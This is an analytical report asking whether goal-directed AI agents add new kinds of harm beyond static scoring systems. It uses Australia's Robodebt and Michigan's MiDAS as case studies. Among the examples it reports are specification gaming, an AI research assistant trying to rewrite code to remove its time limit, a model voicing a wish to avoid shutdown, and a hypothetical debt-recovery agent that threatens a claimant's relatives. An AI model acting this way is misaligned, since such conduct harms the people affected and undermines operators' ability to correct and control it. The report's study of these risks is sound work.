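# What goal-directed AI agents add to the harms of scoring and ranking systems

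## What is being compared, and what would count as a new kind of harm

Automated decision-making is an institution's use of software to make or carry out decisions about people with little or no human review. Banks use it to grant credit, courts to estimate the risk of reoffending, and welfare agencies to decide whom to investigate. Researchers have studied its harms extensively. AI agents are newer systems that receive a goal, choose their own steps towards it and carry them out with tools such as a web browser or a payment system. Scholars disagree about whether agents cause kinds of harm that the older software could not, or mainly cause familiar harms faster and on a larger scale.

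### One task done two ways

Suppose a benefits office wants to recover overpayments. It can install software that compares each claim with tax records, estimates how likely an overpayment is, and flags every claim above a threshold. Such software is a static system, meaning that it applies a fixed rule or trained model to a case and returns a score, rank or decision, but does not choose how to reach an aim. Either the office has decided in advance what follows a flag, such as a letter or a deduction from next month's payment, or a clerk decides at the time. Most such systems are technically simple. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) describe a list they compiled of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour. Most used decades-old statistical methods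 and a small set of hand-picked variables.

The office can instead give an agent access to the claims database, the mail system and the payment system, and instruct it to recover overpayments. The office doesn't tell it whether to begin with the largest debts or the easiest ones, how firm the letters should be, or when to give up. The agent drafts letters, tracks which wording brings in money, adjusts the next batch, and sets up deductions where letters fail. If one of these steps has an effect outside what the office approved, such as a message reaching a claimant's employer, it is an out-of-scope action. If the agent raises its tally of recovered debts by marking disputed cases as settled, it is engaging in specification gaming, which means satisfying the measure of success without doing what the office wanted the measure to capture. A correction is any step by which people stop, reverse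 or change what a system is doing, including switching off the flagging software or revoking the agent's access.

Both scoring systems and goal-directed agents can leave a claimant short of rent. *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024) found that most articles on harm from algorithms never define the word. Those that do usually borrow from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who defined a harm as a setback to an interest, meaning that something in which a party has a stake goes worse than it otherwise would have. Feinberg distinguished harms from wrongs. For example, a claimant who must repay money they really owe is worse off, even though nobody has acted unjustly. Some later writers extend the definition from people to entities, so a company that loses its records is also harmed. A realized harm is one that a real party has suffered, as opposed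 to a demonstration, such as a laboratory test in which an agent harasses fictional claimants.

If harms were classified only by the interest they set back, agents could add almost no new kinds. An agent that wrongly takes $2,000 from a claimant sets back the same interest as a flagging rule that does so. Static systems have also affected interests other than money, such as health. Narayanan and Kapoor report that Epic's tool for predicting sepsis in hospitals missed two thirds of cases. A finer comparison therefore uses a harm profile, which records whom a class of systems harms, by what route, how fast, how visibly and how reversibly. Most of the dispute about agents concerns the route.

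### Agency as a matter of degree

The flagging software and the recovery agent are very different, but many real products fall between them. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) therefore grades systems by four properties rather than dividing them into two kinds.

Underspecification is the degree to which the operator states what to achieve but not how. The instruction to recover overpayments leaves almost all of the method open, whereas the flagging software leaves none of it open. Directness of impact is the degree to which a system's actions affect the world without a person in between. The two systems differ less clearly here, because an office can connect the flagging software directly to the payment system, and it will then dock people's money with no more human involvement than the agent needs. Goal-directedness is the degree to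 which a system acts as if its makers had designed or trained it to reach a particular quantifiable objective, such as the sum recovered. Long-term planning is the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over time in pursuit of a goal, or rest on predictions about the distant future.

Chan and colleagues expect the properties to matter most in combination. In one of their examples, many factory robots are autonomous, running for long stretches with no operator, but they are not agents in the paper's sense because they repeat set movements within the factory and affect only the product. By contrast, a more agentic system for literature reviews needs only a topic from its user, who doesn't have to choose the papers and, in some designs, can't. Someone using a search engine for the same task types the queries, picks the papers and writes the summary.

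Economists study a similar loss of visibility in principal-agent theory, which examines what happens when one party delegates a task to another whose information and incentives differ from its own. The benefits office, as principal, sees the total recovered each month, but it doesn't know why one claimant got four letters and another got none unless someone investigates.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, proposes a rival scale. It measures how complex a system's goals are, how complex the environments are in which it can reach them, how well it adapts to the unexpected, and how reliably it works without supervision. This is largely a scale of competence. Chan and colleagues' four properties are more useful for questions about harm, because an incompetent agent can still be harmful. For example, a clumsy agent with a vague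 instruction and a live payment account would score low on the OpenAI scale but fairly high on the scale of Chan and colleagues.

The white paper also calls agenticness an "impact multiplier", meaning that as systems become more agentic, the effects of AI will come sooner, more often and more strongly. The phrase occurs in a discussion of benefits. Applied to harms, it would mean that agents only speed up and enlarge the harms that already exist. But Shavit and colleagues also imagine a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and finds, too late for a refund, that it has bought an expensive plane ticket to Japan. This is more than a faster or larger version of bad ranking, because a shopping site that only ranks baking ingredients cannot buy a ticket, however often it ranks them badly.

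### What Chan and colleagues predicted

Chan and colleagues call their work a continuation of earlier research on automated decision-making. They write that automated decision-making often has the same diffuse and long-term harms they expect from agents, and that many of its known harms will carry over. They name two differences in their own focus: they study systems that lack low-level instructions, where the operator specifies a task but not how to do it, and systems that make decisions in open-ended environments over long periods without human intervention. They say earlier research passed over such systems because few were in public use.

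The harms they anticipated fall under three heads, and the heads bear on the question of novelty very differently.

Systemic and delayed harms come from actions that each look trivial but together cause damage that is hard to repair. One of the paper's examples is a rent-setting algorithm that may have helped to push up rents across the United States. The paper's account of that case would hold even if the algorithm had not pursued a goal. Goal pursuit does matter in its other example, a recommender system trained to maximise engagement over a long horizon. Several studies cited in the paper show that such a system has an incentive to change what its users want or believe, since changed users can be easier to keep engaged. A system that only predicts the next click has less to gain from changing its users, although the paper notes that even simple predictive algorithms can acquire such incentives,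 depending on how developers train them.

Collective disempowerment would mean that communities lose the capacity to govern themselves. A group might hand over a function such as tax policy to AI agents in one decision, or separate organisations might each see a benefit in delegating a little more, without anyone deciding how much is delegated overall. People would then struggle to understand why the agents act as they do, because an explanation of one decision does not explain a plan made of many. Power might also concentrate in the "coding elite", the sociologists Jenna Burrell and Marion Fourcade's term for the developers, executives, investors and professors who control the underlying software. Chan and colleagues say this would worsen an already extreme concentration of power, so by their own account it amplifies an existing harm.

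They place specification gaming, which they call reward hacking, and instrumental goals under harms yet to be identified. Their example of gaming is a system that developers trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It left the course and circled forever, collecting points and never finishing. An instrumental goal is a subgoal that serves a further goal, and it is convergent if it would serve a wide range of them, as acquiring money would. They cite a finding that further reinforcement learning (training by reward) made a language model express convergent goals more often, with no apparent instruction to do so. These goals included gaining wealth and persuading its operator not to shut it off. They add that expressing a goal is not the same as pursuing it.

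These last two predictions depend most on goal-directedness. In 2023 they also had the weakest evidence, which came from a video game and a model's answers to questions and involved no realized harm. More evidence has appeared since, notably from the agent incidents of 2026.

### The case for novelty

The novelty view holds that some harms arise only because a system pursues a goal, and would not arise from a static system of the same size and speed. The best short argument for this view is that a goal-directed system can do damage while working exactly as built, because it can use any means its tools allow, including ones that nobody considered and so nobody prohibited. The makers of a scoring system, by contrast, could have found the fault behind a wrong score by checking the rule, which existed before the case.

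Chan and colleagues base their argument on that last point. They distinguish agency from bugs and mistakes, and cite evidence that larger models or longer training can abruptly increase gaming, because a more capable model is better at finding ways to score highly that its designers did not foresee. If that holds generally, it is a reason to doubt that agents will follow the history of scoring systems. A better overpayment model produces fewer false debts, but a better debt-recovery agent might find more ingenious ways of seeming to recover debts.

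Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, extend the argument from games to ordinary software. They define an agent as a system that perceives and acts on its environment in a goal-directed and autonomous way. Their most troubling example is an AI research assistant that faced a strict time limit and tried to rewrite the code to remove it, instead of finishing the task in time. A static system would simply have run out of time. The episode was a demonstration in research software and hurt no one, but it shows how an agent could cause harm by changing a restriction on its work.

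Not all of their examples show a new kind of harm. In November 2022 an Air Canada chatbot mistakenly offered a customer a discounted bereavement fare, and in February 2024 a tribunal held the airline to the offer. A misprint on the airline's website could have led to the same dispute. Their imagined assistant that sends a confidential legal brief to people outside the in-house team is harder to classify. Careless junior staff do this too, but a program that only ranks documents does not.

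Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, often sound the most alarmed but are only partly on this side. They rank systems by how much control people give up. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model picks between branches, then selects tools and their inputs, then decides whether to continue and with which step. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. They also sort the risks associated with fourteen values, from accuracy to truthfulness, into those inherent in the underlying model, those that autonomy amplifies, and those where autonomy brings benefits as well as dangers. They have no separate category for risks that a less autonomous system could not pose.

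Some of the specific risks Mitchell and colleagues describe are new. Under safety, they write that operations which seem safe individually could combine harmfully and create new risks that are difficult to prevent. Under security, they argue that developers have a built-in defence at the four lower levels, because they control which code the system can reach, and lose it once the system writes its own code. Their historical example, however, involves a machine with no goal. In 1980 computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and bomber crews ran to their stations before people checked other warning systems and found the error. The incident is a good argument for keeping a person between a system and its effects, but that argument applies equally to static systems.

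### The case for continuity

The continuity view holds that agents mainly speed up and enlarge harms already known from automated decision-making. On this view, institutions harm people when they use poorly controlled software on them. The institution chooses how much freedom the software has, and the software's ability to plan does not make controls on it ineffective.

Johnson and Verdicchio (2017), in *Reframing AI Discourse*, define AI research as the design of artefacts that achieve a goal without a programmer having fully specified the course of action. They argue that the resulting unpredictability stays within limits that people set through the program and the hardware. One of their examples is a trading program that must choose between two equally good companies. Its designers can have it ask the user, take the first name in the alphabet, or choose at random. If it chooses at random,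 even the designers cannot predict the purchase, but they know it will be one of the two companies. Similarly, no one can foresee the path of a robot vacuum cleaner, but it cannot fly. Johnson and Verdicchio use the term "sociotechnical blindness" for forgetting the people who set these limits, and they propose that the term "AI system" should include the staff and institutions around the artefact.

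Chan and colleagues quote Johnson and Verdicchio as an example of the belief that developers fully control what they build, and reply that systems that learn and interact escape this control. Both papers still hold people responsible for the outcome. They differ on how well an operator can predict a system's behavior from the limits on what it can do. A vacuum cleaner's wheels rule out nearly every accident one could worry about, but very little is ruled out for an agent with a browser and a payment account. In 2017 Johnson and Verdicchio could point out that Microsoft's Twitter bot, which had picked up racial slurs from users, had not learned to use internet banking. Gabriel and colleagues describe an assistant that could soon switch a user's phone contract and arrange to transfer the cancellation fees from the user's bank account. Somebody must still connect the assistant to the bank, so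 the argument about responsibility holds, but an operator can no longer predict much from these limits about what the assistant will do once connected.

Narayanan and Kapoor supply the second half of the case. They see AI as a tool that people can and should control, and as continuous with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet. They think the large social risks arise when companies, governments and individuals use AI in their own interests, and that the technology itself only magnifies society's existing weaknesses. They argue mainly against the fear of superintelligence, and neither they nor Johnson and Verdicchio set out to compare agents with benefit software. The continuity view in its present form extends their reasoning to that comparison.

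They concede that reinforcement learning that optimises a single objective over a long horizon is notorious for producing misaligned behaviour, and they cite the same circling boat. But they expect agents built this way to be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended settings. In their view, a robot that stole paperclips because someone asked for them quickly would be shut down and redesigned immediately, and organisations do not give larger roles to systems that fail in minor ones.

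This is persuasive for failures that are easy to recognise. But the recovery agent's worst conduct might look like success, because frightened people who owe nothing also pay, which raises the monthly total. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise the difficulty elsewhere in the essay. They contrast transport, where people can readily trace an injury to a product, with social media, where harm is so hard to attribute that research remains contested and regulators have been slow.

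The continuity view also does not depend on a low opinion of what AI can do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still hold that human and organisational change sets the pace of its effects, and that aligning models is only one part of a broad set of defences that should centre on society's resilience.

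### A working test

Both camps can describe the same incident in their own terms, so a comparison needs a rule for deciding what an incident shows. This report uses its own test, which is whether a harm would still occur if one of the four properties were removed while scale and speed stayed the same. If the harm would disappear, the property adds a new kind of harm, and if it would only shrink, the property amplifies a harm that exists without it.

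Suppose first that the benefits office spreads annual income evenly over the year and so invents debts for people with irregular work, the kind of mistake behind Australia's Robodebt scheme. If flagging software replaced the agent and used the same calculation, it would send out the same false debts just as fast, so goal-directedness played no part in the harm. Now suppose the agent deducts money with no clerk involved. If the office brought back enough clerks to keep up the pace, they would catch some of the false debts but not all, so directness of impact amplified the harm. Finally, suppose the agent discovers that people pay soonest when a letter threatens to inform their families, and it begins to send such letters. Requiring a fixed text would stop the threats, so underspecification added that harm.

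Static software could also have mailed the threat if an official had written it into a template, and the same is true of almost any single act of an agent. The agent should therefore be compared with the static system that the same office would have built for the same purpose, not with every static system that someone could build. If the office would have made the threat anyway, the agent added nothing new. So the test depends on facts about operators as well as software, and those facts are often disputed.

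Some harms may need several properties together. In those cases, removing any one property would prevent the harm, so the harm should be attributed to the combination. Comparisons with what would otherwise have happened also have a known flaw, which Diberardino and colleagues discuss as the pre-emption problem. They do not count an event as a harm if it prevented something worse. If clerks would have bullied the same claimant more harshly, the agent's letters leave the claimant no worse off, yet they reached the claimant by a route that did not exist before. The comparison therefore has to consider how the harm came about as well as whether the claimant ended up worse off.

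A second question, alongside the test, is whether the remedies that work on static systems would still work on agents. With the flagging software, an auditor can run the rule on sample cases, find the fault, correct it once and recompute every past decision. The recovery agent has no single rule to correct and rerun, and Chan and colleagues doubt that studying single decisions can reveal a plan. However, Narayanan and Kapoor list controls that do not depend on knowing why a system acts. The security principle of least privilege gives a program only the access its task requires, so an agent without employers' addresses cannot write to employers. Circuit breakers halt operations past a set threshold, like those stock exchanges introduced after the Flash Crash of 2010. Gabriel and colleagues want a new ethics, but they also ask for fairly traditional safeguards, including logs of actions and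 a check with a person before high-stakes decisions.

The two questions can have different answers. The threatening letters count as a new kind of harm under the test, but an old remedy can stop them. A supervisor can approve every template, though the office then gives up some of the freedom for which it bought the agent. False debts are an old kind of harm, but if the agent has already worked them into several hundred separately negotiated repayment plans, correcting the income calculation will not undo those plans. Someone will have to review each one.

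## What automated benefit systems did without pursuing goals

The false debts in the benefits-office example resemble a real case, known as Robodebt. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used software to demand money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. During part of the same period, the US state of Michigan used a computer system to accuse tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud. Both systems were static, and they are the strongest evidence for the continuity view because they caused harm without pursuing a goal.

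### How Robodebt produced a debt

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry that could compel witnesses, reconstructed how Australia's Department of Human Services checked benefit recipients' earnings. The department, which paid the benefits, had for years compared its records with those of the tax office. Employers reported each worker's pay to the tax office for the whole financial year, while recipients reported their earnings to the department each fortnight. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year in which the two records disagreed, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. Before the department could claim a debt, a compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if the difference remained unexplained, required the employer to supply more detailed pay records.

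Robodebt kept the data matching but dropped most of the investigation. The department planned to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, and later added more years. It sent each person a letter telling them to explain the discrepancy online. If the person didn't reply, or gave an explanation that the department rejected, the software divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights it covered and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight. If that average would have reduced the person's benefit, the software recorded an overpayment and issued a debt, often with a 10 per cent penalty.

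Replying did not always help. Some people confirmed the employer's figure online because it was their correct income for the year, and the software then averaged it without any warning on the screen. Many others never saw a letter because the department wrote to former recipients at addresses that were several years old. Only about 40 per cent of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the department had reason to expect that most would not reply. In *Robodebt*, an essay on the scheme's lessons for public administration, Donald Moynihan writes that the department treated their silence as acceptance of the debt. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those the online system had processed.

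This arrangement moved the burden of proof from the department, which previously had to gather evidence that a debt existed, to the recipient, who now had to show that it didn't. That sometimes required payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, and some employers had since closed. The designers had left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters so that people would use the website, and the debt notices did not explain the calculation. *Use of Automated Decision-Making by Government* (Sacher and Santow, 2025) proposes a law under which individuals would not be held responsible for errors that an automated system had materially caused.

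To collect the debts, the department deducted money from the payments of people still receiving benefits and required former recipients to enter a repayment plan. If they did not respond, it could send debt collectors or seize their tax refunds. Some people first learned of their debt from a collector.

### Why averaging invented debts

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the next 13 on benefit with no earnings. They truthfully report zero earnings in every fortnight on benefit. The software averages their A$26,000 of annual earnings over 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 for each, so it counts A$13,000 as undeclared earnings from the time on benefit.

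The size of the resulting debt depends on the benefit rules. Suppose, as a simplified rule, that the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and a recipient can earn A$150 before losing 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar. Someone who really earned A$1,000 in a fortnight would be A$850 over the limit and lose A$425, leaving a benefit of A$75. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of A$425 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,525 in all. The 10 per cent penalty raises the demand to A$6,077.50, although the person owes nothing.

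Averaging preserves the annual total, so the result agrees with the tax record, but the errors within the year do not cancel out. The software understates the person's income by A$1,000 in each working fortnight, but the person received no benefit then, so there is no credit to set against the debt. The calculation is reliable only for people whose pay was steady throughout the period, and the law did not allow the department to assume that anyone's was. Australia's Social Security Act bases entitlement on what a person actually earns in each fortnight, so that help arrives when income falls.

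Robodebt did its damage without machine learning. Its central operation was division, which relied on the assumption that people's income was stable. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) notes that government departments already held data contradicting this assumption. Anyone who worked through one year of irregular income by hand would have found the fault.

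Carney counts 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people. Moynihan describes recipients who took out loans or sold their cars to pay, and reports that the resulting distress was associated with at least two suicides. In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and to cancel debts not yet paid. Carney puts the refunds and cancellations together at A$1.751 billion. According to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), a judge approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million in June 2026, bringing the total cost to more than A$2.4 billion. About 125,000 claimants will share A$475 million of the new settlement. According to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, they must be paid by the end of 2026, more than eleven years after the first pilot.

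### How officials kept the scheme running

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be lawful. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 said the plan would need new legislation. By the time the proposal reached Cabinet in March, it didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that one official had intentionally misled colleagues at the Department of Social Services while the proposal was being prepared.

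In September 2016 the online system went from a trial with about 1,000 recipients to 20,000 letters a week. The department had not properly evaluated the pilots, and it postponed user testing of the screens until the following year. By December newspapers were running many stories about people whose debts were demonstrably wrong, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, had written to the minister explaining why averaging produced these errors. Moynihan recounts that compliance officers had been objecting since early 2016, first to managers and later to the press.

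The department paused the online system in January 2017 to improve it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, was examining the scheme at the time. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a second official intentionally misled that investigation. The Ombudsman reported in April that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited the report against their critics. The department resumed the scheme and relaunched it over the years under several names, still using averaging each time. Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* lists the names.

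Recipients could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviews government decisions. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, ruled that averaging could not legally establish a debt. The department had declined to attend the hearing, and its written submissions did not address whether averaging was lawful. The department decided it had no grounds to challenge the ruling, corrected that one case and continued averaging. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the senior official in charge of welfare payment appeals admitted to the Royal Commission that she had never read the ruling.

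Carney was not the only tribunal member to question averaging. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, counts 431 first-level decisions between 2016 and 2022 in which the tribunal questioned it, and about 114 in which the tribunal accepted it in the circumstances of the case. The tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, so one recipient's win did not help others. The department appealed none of its losses to the tribunal's higher level, whose decisions usually became public. In May 2018 one of its lawyers advised against an appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". *The Automated Welfare State* (2023), a chapter in a book on automated government, estimates that tribunals corrected only 0.05 per cent of Robodebt's errors.

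In August 2018 an outside law firm sent the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging was not permissible. Officials never asked for a final version. When a recipient named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it to zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on the method. It also consulted the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who advised in September 2019 that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. In November the government announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone, and it conceded a second Federal Court case, Amato.

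The institution was the obstacle to correction throughout. The software could not conceal its method or avoid review by a judge. Its fixed rule made the eventual repair easier, because the government could identify the debts based on averaging and cancel them together. The government could have done this in early 2017, when the fault was already public knowledge.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

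Like Robodebt, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) flagged people for receiving too much, but it also classified them as having done so on purpose, which is a more serious accusation. Government Technology, a trade magazine, reports that MiDAS ran without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015 and reopened cases going back to 2007.

A federal appeals court described how MiDAS worked in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), taking the plaintiffs' allegations as true at that stage of the lawsuit. MiDAS searched for discrepancies between claimants' records and information from employers. When it found one, it sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to the claimant's online account, which many people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. If the claimant did not respond within ten days, or gave answers the program classed as signs of fraud, it issued a fraud finding.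 MiDAS also spread quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter. A person who earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned $500 in every week, including the weeks of the claim.

A fraud finding cost claimants far more than an ordinary overpayment. State law at the time allowed a penalty of up to four times the amount overpaid, so a claimant who had received $1,000 too much could owe $5,000 in repayment and penalties, before interest. The agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

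The state's first review covered 22,427 of the findings. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93 per cent were wrong, and Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the number as 20,965. The 93 per cent is the error rate for findings of fraud, not the share of people who owed nothing. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), most people whose findings it reversed had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended fraud. The agency's progress report that May, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), attributed only 5 per cent of reversals to the absence of any overpayment. The agency was judging its own work, but on its figures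 MiDAS often identified real overpayments and wrongly labelled them as fraud. The system had almost no means of examining a claimant's intent.

The completed review allows a rough comparison between software acting alone and software with a person involved. The agency reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, and 44 per cent of the 22,589 that had started with the computer and then gone to an investigator. The agency had not assigned cases to the two groups at random, so some of the gap may reflect easier or stronger cases. Still, the investigators, like the clerks in the benefits-office example, seem to have stopped some errors and let many others through.

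Claimants sued in federal and state courts. The state agreed to broad reforms in 2017, and by then it was refunding more than $20.8 million. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action begun in 2015, the state argued for years that the claimants could not sue it for damages. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in July 2022 that they could, and the state settled for $20 million that October.

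### The full continuity argument

Automated benefit systems in Australia and Michigan had already done much of what people fear from agents. Both directly demanded money from people when records didn't match, with little or no human judgement. Robodebt, the Australian system, sent out about as many letters in a week as the department had previously reviewed files in a year. Even after the faults became public, the institutions were extremely slow to respond. They went on applying the same rule, so the static systems kept harming people without a feedback loop.

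It was also unclear who was responsible. One Australian department ran Robodebt while another was responsible for the law behind it. Ministers relied on the Ombudsman, who had relied on explanations from the officials under investigation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission examined six people and found serious corrupt conduct by two, but concluded it lacked enough admissible evidence to refer either for prosecution. In Michigan, claimants sued software companies and individual officials as well as the state.

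In each case, the institution set the goal. The Australian government expected the package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". Moynihan notes that officials measured success by gross savings, without regard to accuracy. Michigan had tightened eligibility for benefits two years before MiDAS began, and the share of jobless residents who qualified fell from 40 to 27 per cent by 2019. Steve Gray, a former advocate for claimants who later ran the agency, told Bridge Michigan that this low rate "was baked into the system". The change in the law makes it hard to say how much of the fall the software caused.

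*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, by Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis (2002), explains how institutions could build such systems without anyone noticing how much they had decided in advance. It studied Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. Officials there had once met citizens and used their own judgement. Computers then began to guide their decisions, and later the software settled routine cases without them. Bovens and Zouridis argued that discretion had moved to the people who designed the systems and translated the law into code, whom the usual legal controls barely constrained. They also saw an advantage, since software treats like cases alike. But when a rule is wrong, that consistency spreads the error. Robodebt's misconceived rule reached everyone whose income the department averaged, whereas a compliance officer who misunderstood irregular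 work would have harmed only the people in their own files.

Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) described the legal gap this creates. American law gives people notice and a hearing before the state takes something from them, and it usually lets the public comment before an agency adopts a new rule. An automated system can bypass both protections, because programmers change policy when they code it and the program then applies the altered policy to individuals. Citron reported that programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system. She called for audit trails that would show people which rules the system had applied to their case. Robodebt's unexplained debt notices and MiDAS's questionnaires came years later.

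The continuity argument starts from this history. Software that only divided and compared numbers caused these harms, so the ability to pursue goals cannot be necessary for them. On this view, the best alternative explanation is what the two cases share: an institution that wanted money back from people with little power to resist, and that could impose a loss before anyone had examined the evidence. Such an institution would misuse an agent too, so it should face the same controls whatever software it buys.

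In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor treat AI as a normal technology and look for the main defences against misaligned AI outside the model, in the organisations and security measures around it. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* also calls for institutional reform. Most of the remedies that followed Robodebt were institutional. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies publish the rules behind automated decisions and give people a clear path to review, and that a public body audit those decisions. Parliament replaced the old tribunal with one that must publish significant rulings and report recurring problems to ministers. Kyrou believes that these powers would have brought Robodebt's illegality to the attention of the tribunal's president by March 2017. Carney, whose ruling that month the department ignored, thinks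 the reforms help individuals to correct errors but do little about the structural causes.

Robodebt also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that organisations will not give larger roles to systems that fail in smaller ones. The Department of Human Services took the online system from a small trial to full scale with known problems unresolved. The errors harmed recipients, but false debts looked the same as genuine ones on the department's books. This strengthens the case for blaming institutions but weakens the hope that they will voluntarily restrain a harmful agent.

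### What the argument leaves open

Robodebt and MiDAS show that these harms can occur without agency, but they don't rule out that agency adds to them. Similarly, people who have never smoked get lung cancer, yet smoking causes most cases. To learn what smoking adds, researchers had to compare smokers with non-smokers. Learning what agency adds would require comparing systems that pursue goals with systems that don't. Robodebt and MiDAS are both of the second kind, so studying more cases like them would not provide that comparison.

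*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, finds a similar gap in their essay. It accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. Defenders of the continuity view can answer that they are betting on where harm usually comes from, and that the record of benefit systems makes the bet reasonable. The bet is sound, but it gives little guidance about an agent that does something no benefit system could have done.

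The argument is also persuasive partly because its terms are broad. "Direct action" covers both a program that deducts a fixed sum and an agent that writes to a claimant's employer, and "delay" covers both a fault that critics explained publicly within months and one that nobody can yet describe. Terms this broad make almost any two harmful systems look alike. A harm profile also includes how the harm came about, and every Robodebt debt based on averaging came about in the same way.

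A more fundamental objection is that Robodebt did involve pursuing a goal. Officials wanted savings, and they chose methods that nobody had prescribed in detail. They left a phone number off a letter because behavioural research suggested that people would then go online. They reduced Masterton's debt to zero in the hope of avoiding a judgment. Together, the officials who did the planning and the software that did the arithmetic behaved rather like an agent.

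This supports the continuity view because it shows that institutions have long pursued harmful goals, and an agent would only take over part of the work. It also supports the novelty view because the choice of means caused some of the harm, so it matters if software starts to make that choice too. Officials had to think of each tactic, agree on it and put it in writing, while an agent could try many in an afternoon. Handing the work to an agent might also remove the compliance officers who complained, though that may matter less than it seems because their managers ignored them.

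The static cases make it harder to prove that goal-directed agents add new kinds of harm. Robodebt harmed thousands of people in a week, and its operator denied the problem for years, so neither would be new in a case involving an agent. Evidence of a new kind of harm has to include a harmful step that neither the operator nor its static software would have taken.

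## Agents choose the means: how pursuing a goal differs from computing a score

Officials fixed Robodebt's calculation before the first letter went out, whereas an agent chooses much of its method as it works. An institution with a scoring system can identify nearly everyone at risk in advance, because they are the people in its files. When it uses an agent, who is at risk depends on the plan the agent comes up with.

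### Scoring a case and searching for a plan

A static system computes a score, f(x), from the description of a case, x. In the benefits office, x might contain a claimant's reported earnings and tax record, and f(x) would be the estimated probability of an overpayment. The office chooses a threshold t and acts on every case where f(x) is greater than t, for instance by sending a letter. A faulty f or a badly chosen t will hurt some claimants, but all of them are in the office's records. Before switching the software on, the office could run it over every claim and list everyone who would get a letter.

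Scoring can also harm people the software didn't score. If a wrongful deduction leaves a tenant short of rent, the landlord loses money too. But such losses reach them through someone the software did score, so the office can still trace them from its list.

An agent instead considers sequences of actions, predicts roughly what each would lead to, and carries out one that should serve its goal well. It looks for a plan p = (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) with a high value U(p), where U might be the money recovered by the end of the quarter. Agents built on language models try a step, read the result and try another, so their search is partial and sometimes clumsy, and they don't calculate a true maximum. But the input to U is still a plan, rather than a claimant as it is for f, and a plan can involve anyone the agent's tools can reach.

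The danger comes from combining two of the properties that Chan and colleagues describe. Underspecification determines how many plans are open to the system, and goal-directedness determines how strongly it favours the ones that get results. A program that sent random text to random people would have many options, but it would rarely hit on a threat that works. An agent that always picks the most effective of three approved letters can't do much that the office hasn't already accepted.

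Some software falls between scoring systems and agents. Pricing programs that learn from results can end up keeping prices high together, although each one chooses only a price.

### Harm to someone outside the caseload

Suppose the records show that a claimant owes $1,200, which the claimant disputes. The agent's goal is to recover as much money as possible this quarter. Another standard letter to the claimant has a one-in-five chance of bringing in the full amount, so it is worth $240 on average. But an old form in the file names the claimant's sister as an emergency contact. A letter to her, hinting at prosecution unless the family settles the debt, has a six-in-ten chance of bringing in the full amount. That makes it worth $720 on average, so an agent that chooses by expected recoveries would write to the sister.

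She has never claimed a benefit, and she pays with money she had put aside for a car repair. Her loss has nothing to do with scoring. A better estimate of the overpayment would not have protected her, because the debt, even if it is genuine, is somebody else's.

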